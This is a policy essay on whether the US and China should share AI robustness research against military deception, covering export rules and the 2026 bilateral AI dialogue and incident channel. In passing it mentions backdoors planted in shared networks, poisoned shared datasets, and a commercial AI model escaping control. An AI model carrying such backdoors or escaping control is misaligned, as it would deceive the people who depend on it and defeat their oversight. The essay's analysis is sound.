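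RAND was writing about AI in general, at a time when it judged American technical safety research to be clearly ahead. Its warning that even a few months' lead can matter applies poorly to deception. If a war is likely once in 50 years, the chance that one begins during a particular six months is about 1%. If the dummies have a 70% chance of working and the method has a 70% chance of exposing them, as before, delaying the rival by six months is worth about half a percent of *V*. The delay is worth ten times as much to a state that expects a war within about five years. For other states, RAND's more general argument, that China's armed forces would benefit from AI they could rely on, is stronger.

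Keeping to nontechnical subjects also has a drawback. A shared procedure for reporting incidents would help after a satellite mistook sunlight for missiles, but it would not make such mistakes less common.

Bucknall and colleagues name four risks of cooperating on AI safety research. Cooperation may advance AI everywhere, advance a rival's strategic AI relative to one's own, expose other national secrets, or give a malicious partner a chance to do harm. They assess four areas of research against these risks and find verification and shared protocols easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations. Robustness is not one of the four areas, but the same risks can be applied to it.

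Sharing robustness methods does risk advancing AI everywhere. Bucknall and colleagues point out that safety research can make a system more suitable for use, and robustness methods are meant to do that. But this risk matters little to the launcher owner, because most of these methods are already public and both countries would benefit.

The relative gain depends on which side relies more on deception. The United States keeps its land-based nuclear missiles in silos and others on submarines, while Russia and China keep many of theirs on trucks. If all three learned to expose dummy launchers, Russia and China would lose more than the United States. The owner of the dummies in the running example therefore resembles China more than the United States. American forces do use other kinds of decoys, though, and might need them badly in a war over Taiwan. A Chinese official might still have better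 grounds than an American one for declining to cooperate.

The main danger in joint work is exposing secrets. To test a method on real military images, each side would have to reveal what its sensors can see.

Either side could plant a backdoor in a shared network or poison a shared dataset. For verification tools, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing everything in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. That could also work for a shared library of airliner images, but not for anything that has to stay secret.

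### What each arrangement gives away

A government that decides to help its rival still has to choose how. The table compares five options for the launcher owner.

| What the sharer provides | Example | What it gives away about the dummies | Help against dangerous mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | "Confirm every alarm with a different kind of sensor" | Almost nothing | Some, if officers follow them |
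| General methods | A course on combining sensors | Possibly a great deal | A good deal |
| Joint tests on civilian or neutral data | Sorting airliners, ferries and wildfires | A little, if experts talk too freely | A good deal |
| Trained models | A network that recognises airliners | Very little | A good deal, if the rival trusts it |
| Fixes for particular deceptions | How to spot a known decoy | Everything about that decoy | Little, unless outsiders use the same trick |

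Bucknall and colleagues call principles "protocols" and consider them low in risk because they mostly record what everyone already knows. Governments can agree on a principle without any joint research, by each announcing that it will follow the same rule. But Bucknall and colleagues warn that countries sometimes use standards to serve their own interests. A principle also commits governments to little. Militaries already had rules against shooting down airliners in 1988, when a US warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655.

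General methods vary too much for a single policy to make sense. The launcher owner could teach adversarial training freely but refuse to discuss sensor fusion for vehicles.

Joint tests seem the most promising form of technical help. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured an underground nuclear explosion at the other's test site, and Bucknall and colleagues credit this with helping arms control progress. A robustness version could use images that neither side minds revealing. Each country would run its own software at home on the same pictures of airliners, merchant ships, burning forests and hospitals in bad weather, some altered to imitate an attack by a third party. The two countries would then compare how often their software failed and what had made it fail less.

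The partners could also borrow a precaution from the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. They could agree that no test picture would be sharper than three metres per pixel. That resolution is enough to practise on wildfires and large ships, but a 15-metre launcher would be only five pixels long, and the rival would learn nothing about the details that distinguish a dummy from a real one.

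Bucknall and colleagues mention early work on secure environments that test a model without revealing the test data to the model's owner. Even with such an environment, the two sides would be unwise to include military pictures, because scores alone can give away secrets. Suppose a hidden test contains 100 launcher pictures, ten of which show dummies. The rival submits two versions of its software that differ only in whether they use heat data, and they score 90 and 99. The rival then knows that heat matters, without seeing any of the pictures.

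Audits face the same objection. If outsiders could verify the results, a rival could prove that its warning software had passed a test, and the other state would be reassured without teaching the rival anything. But few governments would let a rival learn how often their warning systems fail, since an attacker would then know how much confusion to expect.

Sharing a network trained to recognise airliners would reveal nothing about launchers. But the rival may fear that the network has a backdoor that makes it classify any bomber with a certain mark as an airliner.

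Sharing a fix for a particular deception makes sense when a third party uses that deception, but such a fix would be the worst thing to share if the sharer uses the deception itself. For example, if both governments fear that a terrorist group or a smaller state will fake ships' positions, each loses little by telling the other how it detects the fakes, unless it fakes positions itself.

### What American export rules allow

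American officials and scientists would also have to obey export rules. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), anyone who exports an item on the US Munitions List generally needs a licence. The list's category for military electronics, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, includes several kinds of equipment that resist deception:

- radar with counter-countermeasures, meaning features that keep it working when an enemy jams or deceives it;
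- radar that recognises targets by their structure, for example a tank as opposed to a car, at a resolution better than 30 centimetres;
- radar that distinguishes a ballistic missile's warhead from debris or countermeasures.

That entry exempts a few basic radar counter-countermeasures, such as switching frequencies, varying the interval between pulses and adjusting the detection threshold to the background noise. Another entry on the list covers jamming and counter-jamming equipment but excludes systems that protect satellite navigation from jamming and spoofing, perhaps because airliners and merchant ships need that protection too. Other export rules can still apply to such systems, but the exclusion shows that American regulators sometimes treat resistance to deception as an ordinary safety feature.

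The regulations also cover defence services, which eCFR's *Defense service* defines to include assisting or training foreigners in designing or developing items on the list. An American engineer who helped a Chinese company build a radar that ignores decoys would therefore need a licence, even without shipping anything.

Published research is largely free of these controls. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* explains that information in the public domain is not subject to the export regulations, though sending it to a country under sanctions may still need a licence. Oklahoma State University quotes a presidential directive that defines fundamental research as basic and applied science whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. A paper on adversarial training clearly fits that definition, so its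 authors can post it where Chinese engineers will read it.

Teaching the same paper to foreign soldiers can require a licence. Brown University's *Defense Services* warns staff that using even public information to train or aid a foreign military unit counts as a defence service. The wording quoted in the University of Washington's *Defense Service* lists informal instruction, correspondence courses and publications as forms of military training. Universities write such pages to keep their staff out of trouble, so they may read the rules more strictly than a court would. Still, a professor who may publish a method for the whole world needs a licence to explain it to a Chinese air defence regiment. The United States has had an arms embargo on China since 1989, so an application would have little chance.

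This is roughly where the line ought to be for someone worried about deception, since personal advice usually helps a rival more than another public paper does. But the rules apply whatever the advice is for. If the students were soldiers, the rules would restrict a lesson on telling airliners from bombers just as they would one on finding launchers. The government can authorise exceptions, so the rules need not prevent an official programme, but they could easily discourage the unofficial meetings between scientists that usually come first.

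### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The two governments held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They held another round in September 2026, just before a summit in Washington. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes that round as their first AI dialogue, presumably meaning the first under the new arrangements.

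After the summit, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House announced the same things but called the technology "super intelligence". An Associated Press report, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), adds that the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, but says the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

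The incident channel could prevent the kind of misunderstanding that Meserole fears without requiring either side to give up any deceptions. Its value depends on details that the governments left open. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that each government should have a way to alert the other quickly if one of its models is involved in something serious, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). That seems to describe a commercial model that escapes control or helps hackers, but it is unclear whether it includes a drone that fires at the wrong ship.

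Who answers the channel could matter a lot. In January 1995, Russian radar crews reported a possible missile attack after Norway launched a research rocket. Norway had told Moscow weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the crews. EconoTimes found that, as of mid-November, there was no public explanation of who would staff the US-China channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in November at a Pacific summit in Shenzhen, where they publicly disagreed about AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back, while Xi asked for cooperation on safety. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that Xi wanted the two countries to keep the technology under human control.

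They seem to have agreed on that last point. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Bessent said on 20 November that the two presidents wanted humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same sentence he said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", which is a much narrower rule. It would cover a strike on a nuclear launcher but might not cover a drone attack on a single truck. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

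A country can keep a person involved in its launch decisions without revealing how it deceives its rival's AI, and Fujimoto and Benz argue that each country may be safer if its adversary's weapons stay under human control. But human control is a weak substitute for robust software, because the person approving a strike usually sees only what the software has selected.

Neither Xinhua's announcement nor the Associated Press's account of the two governments' statements mentions testing or hardening AI. The subject could come up in the new dialogue or in an existing forum between their armed forces. American and Chinese officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss safety at sea and in the air, and they reviewed the past year's record under their joint rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual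 talks* (2026). The officers who write those rules might be well placed to propose a joint test on pictures of airliners and merchant ships, since their own crews would have to decide what to shoot at. The two militaries have already agreed on an agenda for their 2027 meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet sooner, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
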